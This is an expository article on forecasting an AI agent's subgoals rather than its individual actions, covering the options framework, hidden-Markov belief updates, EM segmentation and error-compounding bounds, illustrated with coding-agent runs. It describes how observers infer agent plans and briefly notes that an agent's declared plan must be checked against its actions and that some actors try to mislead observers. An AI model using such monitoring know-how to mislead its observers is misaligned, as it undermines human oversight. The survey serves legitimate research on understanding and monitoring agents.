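# Predicting AI agent behaviour at the level of subgoals rather than primitive actions

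## What it means to forecast an agent's subgoals

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly observing its situation and choosing an action until the task ends. An observer can try to predict every action, or only the agent's subgoals, meaning the intermediate results it works towards over several actions, and the order in which it will take them up. For example, the observer might predict that the agent will reproduce a bug and then change the code, without predicting which commands it will type. The idea predates today's agents. AI researchers have written programs since the late 1970s that infer an actor's plan from its actions, according to *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*.

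### One run, described twice

Coding agents are a convenient example because their actions leave a written record. *SWE-agent* (2024) describes a system that gives a language model a file viewer, a file editor and search commands so that it can fix bugs in a software project. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) traces one run of this system with DeepSeek-R1 as the model. Starting from a bug report, the agent went to the file that contained the bug, nanops.py (step 1). It wrote and ran a test that triggered the bug (steps 2 and 3), then edited the file (step 4). Next it wrote and ran a more thorough test (steps 5 to 7), made a second edit for some corner cases (step 8) and ran the test again (step 9). Then it submitted the fix.

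A run is one complete sequence of this kind, including the observations. The nine steps are its primitive actions, the smallest steps the observer records, and their size depends on the observer. A prompt reproduced in *Lean4Agent* (2026) allows a coding agent one block of code per turn, but the block may chain several shell commands, so another observer could count a single turn as three or four actions. The horizon of a forecast is how far ahead it reaches, normally counted in primitive actions, so "ten actions ahead" can mean rather different distances in two studies.

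The agent's policy produces its actions. The policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state: $\pi(s,a) = \Pr(A_t = a \mid S_t = s)$. In a board game, the state is the position on the board. For an agent built on a language model, the policy is the model together with its prompt and tools, and the state must include the text of the run so far, because the model's next command depends on that text.

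The same run has a much shorter description. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues sort a bug-fixing agent's actions into four phases:

- navigation (N): finding and reading the relevant files
- reproduction (R): writing and running new tests that fail on the faulty code
- patch (P): editing the application's code
- validation (V): writing or running such tests after the edit

The nine steps then become N R2 P V3 P V, where R2 means two consecutive steps in phase R. A forecaster working at this level tries to predict the letters.

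### Options

The standard way to write down a subtask comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn behaviour from rewards. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. $I$ is the set of states in which the option can start, $\pi$ is the policy from which the agent draws actions until the option ends, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it ends on reaching state $s$. In their example of opening a door, the option can start wherever there is a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open.

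"Reproduce the bug" can be described the same way. It can start once the agent has the bug report, its policy writes and runs tests, and it ends when a test fails in the way the report describes. A real agent may also give up after several attempts, which the simplest options cannot represent because their $\beta$ depends only on the current state. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options whose policy and ending depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

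A primitive action is itself an option, one that always ends after a single step. This lets the framework describe all of an agent's behaviour as a policy over options: choose an option, follow it until it ends, choose another. Any such policy implies an ordinary policy over primitive actions, which Sutton and colleagues call flat. The flat policy has a property that matters to an observer. Even when the choice of option depends only on the current state, and each option's actions do too, the next primitive action usually depends on history as well, because it depends on which option is under way. Two agents may have the same file open, one to find the bug and the other to check its fix, and they will do different things next. An observer who can tell which option is running knows something that the file on the screen does not reveal. (With a language-model agent the clue may well be somewhere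 in the transcript, but the observer still has to extract it.)

An option is a way of reaching a subgoal. Sutton and colleagues formalise the subgoal by assigning a value to each state in which an option might end, with higher values for better outcomes, and then train the option's policy using those values. They take the subgoals as given and say that they do not address where subgoals come from. The framework therefore provides a notation for behaviour organised around subgoals, but not a method for identifying a particular agent's subgoals.

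*Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) uses a hierarchy with exactly two levels. A top-level policy, the meta-controller, picks a subgoal, and a separate subpolicy for that subgoal picks primitive actions until the subgoal is finished. An agent leaving a building picks "go to the elevator", then "take the elevator down", then "walk out", and each of these takes many small movements. If a run has at most $H_{\text{HI}}$ subgoals and each lasts at most $H_{\text{LO}}$ actions, the whole run has at most $H_{\text{HI}} \times H_{\text{LO}}$ actions. In a run of ten subgoals with twenty actions each, a forecaster has ten subgoals to predict instead of two hundred actions.

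### The general forecasting problem

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give a definition wide enough to cover both kinds of forecast. Write $H_{t:T}$ for everything that happens from step $t$ to the end of the run: states, actions and rewards. The forecaster chooses a function $f$ of that future and estimates

$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(H_{t:T}) \mid S_t, A_t\big),$$

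the probability of each value of $f$, given the current state and action. Knowing the policy exactly is not enough to compute this, because the policy gives the probability of an action only once the state is known, and the future states are not.

The choice of $f$ determines what is being predicted. If $f$ returns the next five actions, $(A_{t+1}, \dots, A_{t+5})$, the problem is ordinary action prediction, which Chung and colleagues test on agents that play a box-pushing puzzle. If $f$ returns 1 when some event occurs within the next $L$ steps and 0 otherwise, the problem is event prediction. They give the example of predicting whether a self-driving car will run a red light within a minute. For the coding agent, the event might be deleting a file within the next twenty commands.

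A subgoal forecast is a third choice of $f$, which Chung and colleagues do not consider. Here $f$ labels each future step with its phase, merges consecutive repeats, and returns the first three phases after the current one, $(Z_1, Z_2, Z_3)$. In the run above, the correct forecast after step 1 is R, P, V, which covers six actions. After step 4 it is V, P, V, which covers five. The horizon of a subgoal forecast therefore varies with the agent's pace, so a fair comparison with a flat forecast has to convert one into the other.

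The three forecasts can be derived from one another in only one direction. The full distribution over future runs determines the probability of "R, P, V", which is the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that fit it. Getting from "R, P, V" back to the commands also requires a model of how this agent reproduces, patches and validates.

### Merging steps and dropping detail

A description of a run can become coarser in two ways, and studies often conflate them. Merging steps groups consecutive actions into subtasks, which shortens the sequence. Dropping detail keeps every action but records only its type, so the sequence stays the same length and each entry contains less information. Steps 1 to 4 of the example become "open, create, run, edit" (four entries) when detail is dropped, and "navigate, reproduce, patch" (three entries) when steps are merged.

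In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) records each run as a list of tool calls, each with a tool name and arguments, and compares repeated runs of the same task once by the names and once by the arguments. Comparing only the names drops detail but does not merge steps. If the names turn out to be more regular than the arguments, the runs are more consistent when described in less detail, but this leaves open whether an agent's subtasks are more regular than its individual calls.

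Phase labels usually both drop detail and merge steps. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first identifies each action by its type and arguments. It then replaces each action with its phase, which drops detail, and compresses consecutive actions in the same phase, which merges steps. With the paper's three phases of localization (L), patching (P) and validation (V), a run on a fault in the web framework Django becomes L5 P5 L P V. The paper also removes the counts to get L P L P V, which no longer shows how many actions each phase took. Merging steps need not lose this information. Le and colleagues keep, under each subgoal, the full list of states and actions that carried it out.

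How regular an agent's behaviour looks also depends on whether the observer counts the order of its actions. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) measured how consistently agents behaved when run repeatedly on the same cases. Across 50 compliance cases, Anthropic's model Sonnet used the same set of tools every time a case was repeated, but it called them in the same order every time in only 22 cases.

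### Where the labels come from

Someone has to name subgoals before anyone can forecast them. A forecaster's subgoal vocabulary, the list of subgoals it can name, can come from three sources.

The first is the observer. Research on coding agents relies heavily on lists of phases that researchers draw up themselves, with fixed rules for assigning commands to each phase. These lists differ. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) uses five categories: localize, reproduce, fix, verify and other. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses thirteen symbols. A script that reproduces the bug has its own category in the first, but is classed as validation in the second and as localization in the 2025 scheme of Liu, Chen and colleagues. Some of the thirteen symbols also depend on the action's result, so an edit followed by a syntax error gets a different symbol from a clean edit.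 Forecasting those symbols requires forecasting the environment's response as well as the agent's choice.

The rules also have to depend on context. In the 2025 scheme, running a Python script counts as localization before the first edit to the application's code and as validation afterwards, even if the command is identical. Careful rules can still be reliable. For the four-phase list, two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and Liu and colleagues report almost perfect agreement among the three sets of labels (0.99 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is full agreement). But the sample included only the first occurrence of each phase in a run, so it did not test the labels on later returns to a phase. This agreement also shows only that people can apply the list consistently, not that the agent's own computation divides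 at the same places.

A second source of subtasks is the behaviour itself. An algorithm can search many runs for recurring stretches, or for states that successful runs tend to pass through, and treat these as subtasks. They depend less on the observer's preconceptions, but they are unlabelled, so someone still has to work out what each one is.

The third source is the agent's declared plan, the list of steps it states before it acts. *Lean4Agent* prompts the agent to explain its reasoning before each command and to plan its future actions. Such plans are easy to collect and can include subgoals that no observer thought to list, but they are only statements about behaviour, so the observer has to check them against the actions that follow. In the older literature on people and software agents, the review *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* describes systems in which the observer asks the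 actor about its plans, as well as adversarial cases in which the actor tries to mislead the observer.

A declared plan differs from an instructed one, which the developer writes into the prompt. SWE-agent's prompt instructs the model to navigate, reproduce, patch and validate, but in another run that Liu, Dehghan and colleagues trace, the agent navigated for three steps, patched at the fourth and submitted. A forecaster who had copied the instructions would have wrongly predicted reproduction and validation phases.

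### Recognition, forecasting and scores

Recognition means inferring the subgoal an agent is pursuing now, while forecasting means predicting the ones that come next. When the coding agent opens a test file, it might still be looking for the bug or already be checking a fix. An observer who misjudges which of these it is doing will often mispredict what it does afterwards.

The older terms, goal recognition and plan recognition, draw slightly different distinctions. Goal recognition means inferring an agent's final goal from its actions so far. Plan recognition also infers the steps towards that goal, past and future, so it includes some forecasting. Many plan-recognition programs search a plan library for plans that contain every observed action. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes this library as a hierarchy with top-level goals above, sub-plans below them and primitive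 actions as the leaves. The same step can count as a goal or an action, depending on which level of the hierarchy is being considered. In the review's example, "Go to bakery" is a goal for someone leaving the house but an action for someone who wants bread.

Three scores recur in this research. Exact match counts a forecast as correct only if every element is correct, so a forecast with four of five actions right scores 0. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the forecast sequence into the real one. Yagubyan divides it by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1, so identical sequences score 1. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is very high for confident mistakes.

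If a forecaster predicts N R P V for the example run, whose phases were N R P V P V, exact match gives a score of zero. The edit distance is 2, for the two missing phases, and the similarity is $1 - 2/6$, or about 0.67. *Ego4D* (2021), which scores forecasts of people's next 20 actions in first-person video, uses edit distance because it tolerates some error in the order of events. It also scores verbs and nouns both separately and together, and the verb score ignores which objects are involved.

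Scores for predicting subgoals can't be compared directly with scores for predicting primitive actions. A forecaster's probability for the subgoal "patch" is the sum of its probabilities for every edit that would count as a patch, so it can never be lower than its probability for the particular edit the agent made. Its log loss on subgoals is therefore never worse than its log loss on actions, even if the agent's subgoals follow no particular pattern. A good subgoal score is informative only when compared with a baseline that also predicts subgoals, such as a forecaster that always names the subgoal that most often follows the current one.

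## How a hierarchical behaviour model infers and forecasts subgoals

To forecast an agent's next subgoal, an observer needs to recognise the current one, which a record of states and actions rarely shows directly. A hierarchical behaviour model specifies how a hidden subgoal produces visible actions, so the observer can infer the current subgoal from the actions and then forecast the next one.

### The generative model

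*Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM* (Zhang and Paschalidis, 2020) models each step of an agent's behaviour as three random draws. Suppose the agent was following option $o_{t-1}$ and is now in state $s_t$.

1. The option ends with probability $\beta_{o_{t-1}}(s_t)$. Otherwise it continues, and $o_t = o_{t-1}$.
2. If the option ended, a high-level policy picks the next one with probability $\pi_{\text{hi}}(o_t \mid s_t)$. It may pick the same option again.
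3. The low-level policy of the current option picks a primitive action with probability $\pi_{\text{lo}}(a_t \mid s_t, o_t)$.

The environment then produces a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the cycle repeats. The product of all these probabilities is the probability of a whole run, including its hidden options.

The observer sees the states and actions, but not the options or when they end. The hidden Markov model is a standard statistical tool for this kind of problem. It assumes that an unobserved variable changes over time and produces a visible signal at each step. Here the option is the unobserved variable and the action is the signal.

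It is convenient to merge the first two draws into one probability of moving from option $o'$ to option $o$:

$$T_s(o \mid o') = \beta_{o'}(s)\,\pi_{\text{hi}}(o \mid s) + \big(1-\beta_{o'}(s)\big)\,\mathbf{1}[o = o'],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[o=o']$ is 1 if the two options are the same and 0 otherwise. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, use this form so that a single neural network can learn both draws. The observer loses nothing, because an option that ends and immediately restarts produces the same actions as one that continues. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar simplification, removing the end markers from the hidden sequence to get an equivalent algorithm.

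### Updating the belief

The observer's belief is a probability for each option, given everything seen so far. Giammarino and Paschalidis (2021), in *Online Baum-Welch algorithm for Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, derive the rule for updating it after each action:

$$\chi_t(o) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{lo}}(a_t \mid s_t, o)\,\sum_{o'} T_{s_t}(o \mid o')\,\chi_{t-1}(o').$$

The sum accounts for the possibility that the agent has switched options since its last action. The factor in front of the sum then gives more weight to the options under which the new action was likely, and rescaling makes the results add up to 1.

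For example, a coding agent might have two subgoals, "reproduce" and "patch". The probabilities here are invented and, for simplicity, do not depend on the state. The observer assigns probability 0.7 to "reproduce" and 0.3 to "patch". At each step, the agent switches from "reproduce" to "patch" with probability 0.2, and from "patch" to "reproduce" with probability 0.1. The action "run test" has probability 0.6 under "reproduce" and 0.2 under "patch".

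The agent runs a test. Before counting the test as evidence, the probability of "reproduce", allowing for a possible switch, is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, which leaves 0.41 for "patch". Multiplying each by the probability of running a test under that subgoal gives 0.59 × 0.6 = 0.354 and 0.41 × 0.2 = 0.082. The new belief in "reproduce" is 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.082) = 0.81.

Only the ratio of the two action probabilities affects the result. The test was three times as likely under "reproduce", so the odds on "reproduce" tripled. If the test had been equally likely under both subgoals, the odds would not have changed. Dropping detail can hurt recognition in this way. For example, "run test" may be ambiguous when the name of the test file would have identified the subgoal.

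The environment's probabilities $P$ cancel out of the update because, once the state and action are known, the next state has the same probability under every option. An observer can therefore recognise a subgoal without being able to predict what the agent's commands will return. In *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024) treat this independence between option and next state as necessary for a hidden variable to count as a subgoal.

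### Rolling the model forward

To forecast, the observer applies the switching probabilities again, with no new action to weigh. One step ahead, the probability of "reproduce" is 0.81 × 0.8 + 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.67. Two steps ahead it is 0.57, and ten steps ahead it is 0.35. By then the observed test has almost no influence on the forecast, which is approaching one third, the long-run share of time that an agent with these switching rates spends on "reproduce".

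A hierarchical model can also forecast the next primitive action by averaging over the subgoals the agent might be pursuing. Here, the probability that the agent runs a test again is 0.67 × 0.6 + 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.47.

An observer can also forecast which subgoal comes next, rather than which one the agent will be following at a given step. If the agent is following $o'$ and the switching probabilities are constant, the next different option is $o$ with probability $T(o \mid o') / (1 - T(o' \mid o'))$. With only two subgoals, the other one always comes next, so the observer's probability that "patch" is next equals its probability that the agent is now on "reproduce", which is 0.81. This forecast does not become less certain when the switch is further away, but in this example it can be no more accurate than the observer's inference of the current subgoal.

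The model also forecasts how long the agent will stay in a subgoal. If the switching probability $c$ is constant, a stay lasts $1/c$ steps on average, which is 5 steps for "reproduce" and 10 for "patch". The full distribution is less plausible than these averages. A stay lasts exactly $k$ steps with probability $c(1-c)^{k-1}$, so one step is the most likely length. The expected remaining time also doesn't depend on how long the agent has already spent on the subgoal. The model therefore predicts that an agent that has failed to reproduce a bug fifteen times will keep trying, on average, for as long as one that has just started.

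Letting an option's probability of ending depend on the state removes this restriction. An option for reproducing a bug might almost never end until a test fails in the right way, and then end at once. *OneDemo* (2026) calls behaviour at the level of options semi-Markov, the standard term, which means that the number of steps between choices of option can vary.

State-dependent endings make forecasting harder, however, because the relevant states are in the future and $P$ no longer cancels. To forecast when the agent will finish reproducing the bug, the observer has to forecast what its tests will print. Summing over every possible continuation is usually infeasible, so in practice the observer would simulate many continuations and count how often each subgoal follows.

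### Recognition with hindsight

Once a run is over, the observer can also use later actions to infer what the agent was doing earlier, which is called smoothing. Suppose that after the test the agent edits the application's code, which has probability 0.05 under "reproduce" and 0.5 under "patch". The probability that the agent was on "reproduce" when it ran the test then falls from 0.81 to 0.57, because the edit is more likely if the agent had already moved on to "patch".

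Labels made with hindsight can therefore differ from the best judgement available at the time. *Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent* (2026) has a language model divide each run of an agent operating a graphical interface into subgoals after reading the full sequence of actions. A forecaster may reasonably try to predict these labels, but it should not receive them as input, because its score would then reflect information that no observer would have had during the run.

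*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) also uses a language model to split recorded runs into segments, but instructs it that the agent's first observation in each segment must justify the subgoal. This limits hindsight in the wording of the labels, but the model still has access to the whole run when it decides where to split it.

### Learning from labelled subgoals

Inferring and forecasting subgoals both require the model's probabilities, which are easiest to estimate when the training runs are already labelled with subgoals. In what Le and colleagues call hierarchical behavioural cloning, an expert demonstrates the task and labels each stretch of actions with its subgoal. Ordinary supervised learning can then train both levels of the model. The meta-controller learns to predict the subgoal from the state in which the expert chose it, and each subpolicy learns to predict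 actions by training on the stretches labelled with its subgoal. If the model must also learn when a subgoal ends, the expert marks the endings too.

Labelling every action is laborious, so Le and colleagues also built an interactive version. The learner attempts the task, and the expert steps in only if it fails. The expert then gives the correct subgoals and reviews the run until the learner chooses a wrong one, correcting primitive actions only where the learner chose the right subgoal but failed to achieve it.

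If labelling a sequence takes effort equal to its length and checking a result takes one unit, the bounds give a ratio of hierarchical to flat labelling effort of $(2H_{\text{HI}} + H_{\text{LO}})/(H_{\text{HI}}H_{\text{LO}})$. For ten subgoals ($H_{\text{HI}} = 10$) of twenty actions each ($H_{\text{LO}} = 20$), the ratio is one fifth. It excludes the effort of checking whether each run succeeded, which both methods require. In a maze of sixteen rooms, with subgoals such as going to the room to the north, the interactive learner approached a 100% success rate in fewer than 1,000 episodes.

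Some researchers avoid labelling recordings afterwards by having demonstrators select the subgoals themselves. In *SPLASH!* (2025), human demonstrators chose among preprogrammed subtask behaviours, so each choice was already a label. Training on these choices captured the demonstrators' overall strategy from less data than training on low-level actions. An outside observer of an AI agent can seldom do this, because the agent issues commands and tool calls rather than choosing from the observer's list.

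The format of a tool-using agent's output provides some boundaries. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) treats each run as a sequence of options of three kinds: writing code for the system to execute, digesting the output, and giving the final answer. A run with $K$ tool calls has $2K+1$ of these segments, and fixed markers in the text show where each one ends, so the boundaries don't have to be inferred. But the segments are much smaller than a subgoal like "reproduce the bug", so a forecast that the agent will digest the next tool output reveals little about what it is working towards.

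### Learning from states and actions alone

Without labels, both the options and the policies are unknown, though either would be easy to estimate given the other. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a guess at the policies and alternates between estimating the options and the policies. In the expectation step, it uses smoothing to compute the probability of each option at every step of the run. In the maximisation step, it refits the policies as in supervised learning, but with fractional labels. The test in the example above would count as 0.57 of a training example for "reproduce" and 0.43 of one for "patch".

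Zhang and Paschalidis corrected an earlier algorithm of this kind, which had ignored the way future states depend on the current option, and proved that their version can recover the true policies. Write $\theta^*$ for the true parameters and $\theta^{(n)}$ for the estimate after $n$ rounds. Given a long enough record, with high probability,

$$\|\theta^{(n)} - \theta^*\| \;\le\; \kappa^n\,\|\theta^{(0)} - \theta^*\| + \frac{\Delta}{1-\kappa}.$$

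Each round shrinks the error from the initial guess by a factor $\kappa$, and a longer record can make the error $\Delta$ from limited data as small as desired.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The agent really does follow a hierarchical policy of the assumed form, and the learner knows that form, including the number of options.
- States and actions come from finite sets, and every action, ending and choice of option always has some probability.
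- The process is already in statistical equilibrium when recording begins.
- The initial guess is close enough to the truth.
- With unlimited data, each round would bring the estimate closer to the truth, so that $\kappa < 1$. (The proof also needs technical conditions that give each round a unique best update.)

The proof also required a change to the options framework. Whenever an option would continue, a randomly drawn option has a small fixed chance of replacing it. This helps the influence of the starting point fade over time, which is necessary for the proof.

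Zhang and Paschalidis tested the algorithm on a toy problem with four states, two options and three unknown parameters, using records of 5,000 to 10,000 steps. The error fell exponentially at first, and longer records gave better estimates. After about 300 rounds the average error rose slightly, because the algorithm converged to a poor solution on some records. They could not verify that $\kappa < 1$ even in this small example, and they expect the condition to be hard to check in practice.

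A coding agent breaks several of these assumptions. Its runs start with navigation and end with a submission, so they are not in equilibrium, and its full transcript never returns to an earlier state. Run length is a smaller problem because an observer can pool many runs, which Zhang and Paschalidis say makes learning easier. Their theorem shows that hidden options can be recovered from actions alone, but it does not guarantee that the options an algorithm extracts from an agent's logs are the true ones.

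This version of EM goes through the entire data set in every round. Giammarino and Paschalidis developed an online version that processes each state and action once and then discards it. It maintains the belief $\chi_t$ and a running table of how often each combination of options, endings, states and actions has probably occurred. They compared the two versions on a grid world and three simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, with two options and equal training time. The versions performed similarly on the control tasks, but the online version did better on the grid world, where the record was long relative to the number of distinct states and actions. A forecaster can use the online version to learn the model and recognise options while the agent is still running.

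### Segmentations that fit equally well

EM searches for the parameters that make the observed actions most probable. In *Learning Options via Compression*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out that this criterion often does not distinguish good options from useless ones. A model can reproduce the data perfectly with a single option that covers the whole run, in which case its low-level policy is just a flat model, or with options that each last one step, in which case choosing an option amounts to choosing an action.

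The researchers generated 2,000 demonstrations in a grid world where an agent picks up three objects in a given order, and checked whether learned options ended where the agent had just picked up an object. Two methods that only maximise likelihood showed the one-step failure, learning options that lasted a single action. They found almost every pickup (recall of at least 0.99), but only 19% of the boundaries they drew were at pickups. Forcing options to last at least three steps raised that share to no more than 27%, and recall fell to 0.53. The researchers' own method, which adds a penalty on description length, reached 90% with a recall of 0.94.

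Moderate errors are harder to detect because they don't noticeably worsen the model's fit to the data. Jiang and colleagues also built sequences of coloured frames from known three-frame patterns. Models with and without the penalty fitted the data about equally well, with losses of 2,838 and 2,868 and overlapping error ranges. But the model without the penalty often drew boundaries in the middle of a pattern. It scored 0.82 for finding the true boundaries, on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.91 for the model with the penalty.

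The penalty is the number of options per run multiplied by the entropy of the options used, which measures how many bits it takes to specify each one. For example, the bug fix that Liu, Dehghan and colleagues traced has a penalty of about 11.5 bits when divided into its six phases, N R P V P V. Treating each of its nine steps as a separate option with the same four labels raises the penalty to about 16.5 bits, so the penalty favours the phases. But using one option for everything would reduce the penalty to zero. The requirement to predict the actions well rules out that solution only if a single policy predicts them badly.

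A single policy predicts badly in the grid world because the recorded state omits the list of objects to collect, so two agents can stand on the same square and head for different objects. Qiu and colleagues use a similar ambiguity to define subtasks, as the smallest set of options in which no option contains two different policies for the same state. For example, if some drivers turn left at a crossroads and others turn right, they are following different options.

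Neither criterion works in the same way for a language-model agent if the observer treats the whole transcript as the state. The transcript contains the instructions and never repeats, so a single policy that is flexible enough could predict the actions without any options. The observer has to use a reduced state, such as the open file and the result of the last command, to find subgoals by these methods. The options found will then depend partly on what the observer left out.

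Other researchers constrain the options directly. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) combines a compression term with a cap on the number of skills. Chen and colleagues warn that an earlier method may collapse into a single policy for the whole task when subtask labels are missing, so they reward the learner for options that a second network can identify from the run so far. Giammarino and Paschalidis use one penalty to keep the low-level policies distinct and another to make the learner use all options about equally often. The equal-use penalty suits a library of reusable skills better than a description of a particular agent, which may use its options unevenly. In the traced bug fix, for example, the agent spent four of its nine steps on validation and one on navigation.

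Even when the boundaries are right, the options' labels are arbitrary, because swapping the labels of option 1 and option 2 throughout does not change the probability of any action. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, proves a similar result for hidden actions. Under his assumptions, data from sufficiently varied demonstrators determine the actions except for their labels, and a small amount of labelled data determines the labels. For subgoals too, the practical compromise is probably to let an algorithm propose the segments and have people label a sample. Full automation is still uncommon. *SoK* (2026), a survey of skills in language-model agents, finds that most systems advertised as learning autonomously still rely on set curricula, demonstrations or explicit rewards.

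### Forecasting an agent instead of imitating it

Most of these algorithms come from imitation research, which aims to build a program that performs a task as well as an expert. In the interactive method of Le and colleagues, for example, the expert labels the learner's runs with good next subgoals. A model that forecasts someone else's agent instead needs to learn the subgoals the agent actually pursued, including the bad ones. The segmentation prompt in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* is closer to what forecasting needs because it requires the labelling model to keep every mistake and loop in its original order.

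Imitation and forecasting also need different tests. Le and colleagues measured how often their learner completed the maze, and Giammarino and Paschalidis measured reward relative to the expert's. An imitator can do well on these measures while taking a different route from the expert, but a forecaster that predicts the wrong route has failed. Options can also be useful for imitation without being right. In one comparison by Jiang and colleagues, options that seemed to end at random places helped an agent learn new three-object tasks about as fast as options that ended at pickups, probably because they still moved the agent towards objects. If a forecaster reported those options to a person, their boundaries would have no evident meaning.

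Imitation is also easier than forecasting at run time. An imitator chooses its own option, so it knows which one is active, and it observes each response from the environment. A forecaster must keep estimating which option is active in another system and must predict the environment's responses.

Pre-trained language models offer a way to forecast without fitting an explicit hierarchy. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) reports that a language model, given a sequence from a hidden Markov model in its prompt, often predicts the continuation almost as accurately as an algorithm that knows the true parameters. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) adds that these predictions regularly beat those of classical inference methods given the same data, and describes the mechanism as an open question. These results concern sequences with a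 simple hidden structure, so they do not establish that a language model can forecast another agent's subgoals. The switching probabilities are also difficult to extract from the model's internal representations, so an observer may forecast the next action well without learning which subgoal the agent is pursuing or how long that subgoal is likely to last.

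## Why errors might grow more slowly at the level of subgoals

An observer can forecast an agent's next action without knowing its subgoal, so the case for predicting subgoals rests mainly on longer horizons. It has three premises:

1. Errors accumulate with each prediction in a sequence.
2. A run contains far fewer subgoals than primitive actions.
3. A forecaster's error rate on subgoals is not higher in the same proportion.

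If all three hold, a forecast of a run's subgoals is more likely to be right from start to finish than a forecast of its actions.

### The break-even point

If a run has ten subgoals of twenty actions each and errors are independent, a forecaster that gets each action wrong with probability 0.02 gets all 200 right with probability $0.98^{200} = 0.018$. A forecaster that gets each subgoal wrong with probability 0.05 gets all ten right with probability $0.95^{10} = 0.60$, which is 34 times as high.

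With $L$ actions per subgoal and an error of $\epsilon$ per action, the two forecasts are equally likely to be entirely right when the error per subgoal is

$$\epsilon_{\text{sub}} = 1 - (1-\epsilon)^L.$$

Here that is $1 - 0.98^{20} = 0.33$. The advantage disappears once the forecaster gets a third of the subgoals wrong.

A forecaster that correctly predicts all twenty actions in a subgoal also gets the subgoal right, because the actions determine its label. Converting action forecasts into labels would therefore give an error of at most 33% per subgoal, and lower if some wrong actions still belong to the right subgoal. So the increase from 0.018 to 0.60 comes at least partly from labels being easier to predict than actions. It doesn't show that a hierarchical model would beat a flat model whose forecasts were converted into subgoals.

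The numbers also depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Errors may cluster in unusual runs. In the extreme case where they all fall in the same few runs, the action forecast would be entirely right in 98% of runs and the subgoal forecast in 95%, with the same average error rates as before.

### Whether errors have to compound

If the observer sees each real action before predicting the next one, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the length of the run. An observer who is wrong about 2% of actions makes four mistakes, on average, in a run of 200. But if the observer forecasts the whole run in advance, each prediction builds on earlier ones, so one mistake can cause others.

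Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor has an error rate of $\epsilon$ when it receives the correct previous item as input. When it has to use its own predictions instead, its expected number of mistakes over $T$ items is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

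For 200 actions at 2% error, this gives 88 mistakes instead of four. For ten subgoals at 5% error, it gives about two instead of 0.5. Errors compound in both cases, but over fewer steps for subgoals.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's shortfall relative to the expert can grow with the square of the number of steps, $T$. If the imitator disagrees with the expert at a rate of $\epsilon$ on states from the expert's own runs, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the imitator's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$.

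*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains the square by supposing that the imitator makes its first mistake at step $t$, with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and is then lost for the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. On this account, an action forecast in the invented run stays on track, on average, for 48 of the 200 actions, and a subgoal forecast for 7.6 of the ten subgoals, which cover about 152 actions.

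The assumption that a simulation never recovers from an error is pessimistic. A coding agent that opens the wrong file can close it and carry on, and a simulation of that agent can do the same. Ross and colleagues show that if one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the expert's remaining cost, the imitator's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon$, which is linear in the horizon $T$ when $u$ is constant. This requires $\epsilon$ to be the error rate on the states the imitator reaches. Their algorithm keeps that rate low by asking the expert what it would do in those states. An observer could do this by restarting the agent from simulated states, but not with logs alone.

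A worst-case bound also doesn't mean that every learner will do badly. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth concerns one particular learner, and that ordinary behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's actions, would solve it perfectly after a single demonstration. But they also prove that every learner has a shortfall of order $|S|T^2/N$ on some problem, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $N$ the number of demonstrations. The difficulty comes from states that no demonstration visited, where the learner can only guess. Knowing how the environment responds to actions reduces the bound's growth from $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$ when the expert is deterministic.

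Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which the horizon drops out altogether. The learner chooses from a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert's, and picks the one with the lowest log loss on $n$ recorded runs. For a deterministic expert, their proof implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr(\text{any disagreement during a run}) \;\le\; \frac{8\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

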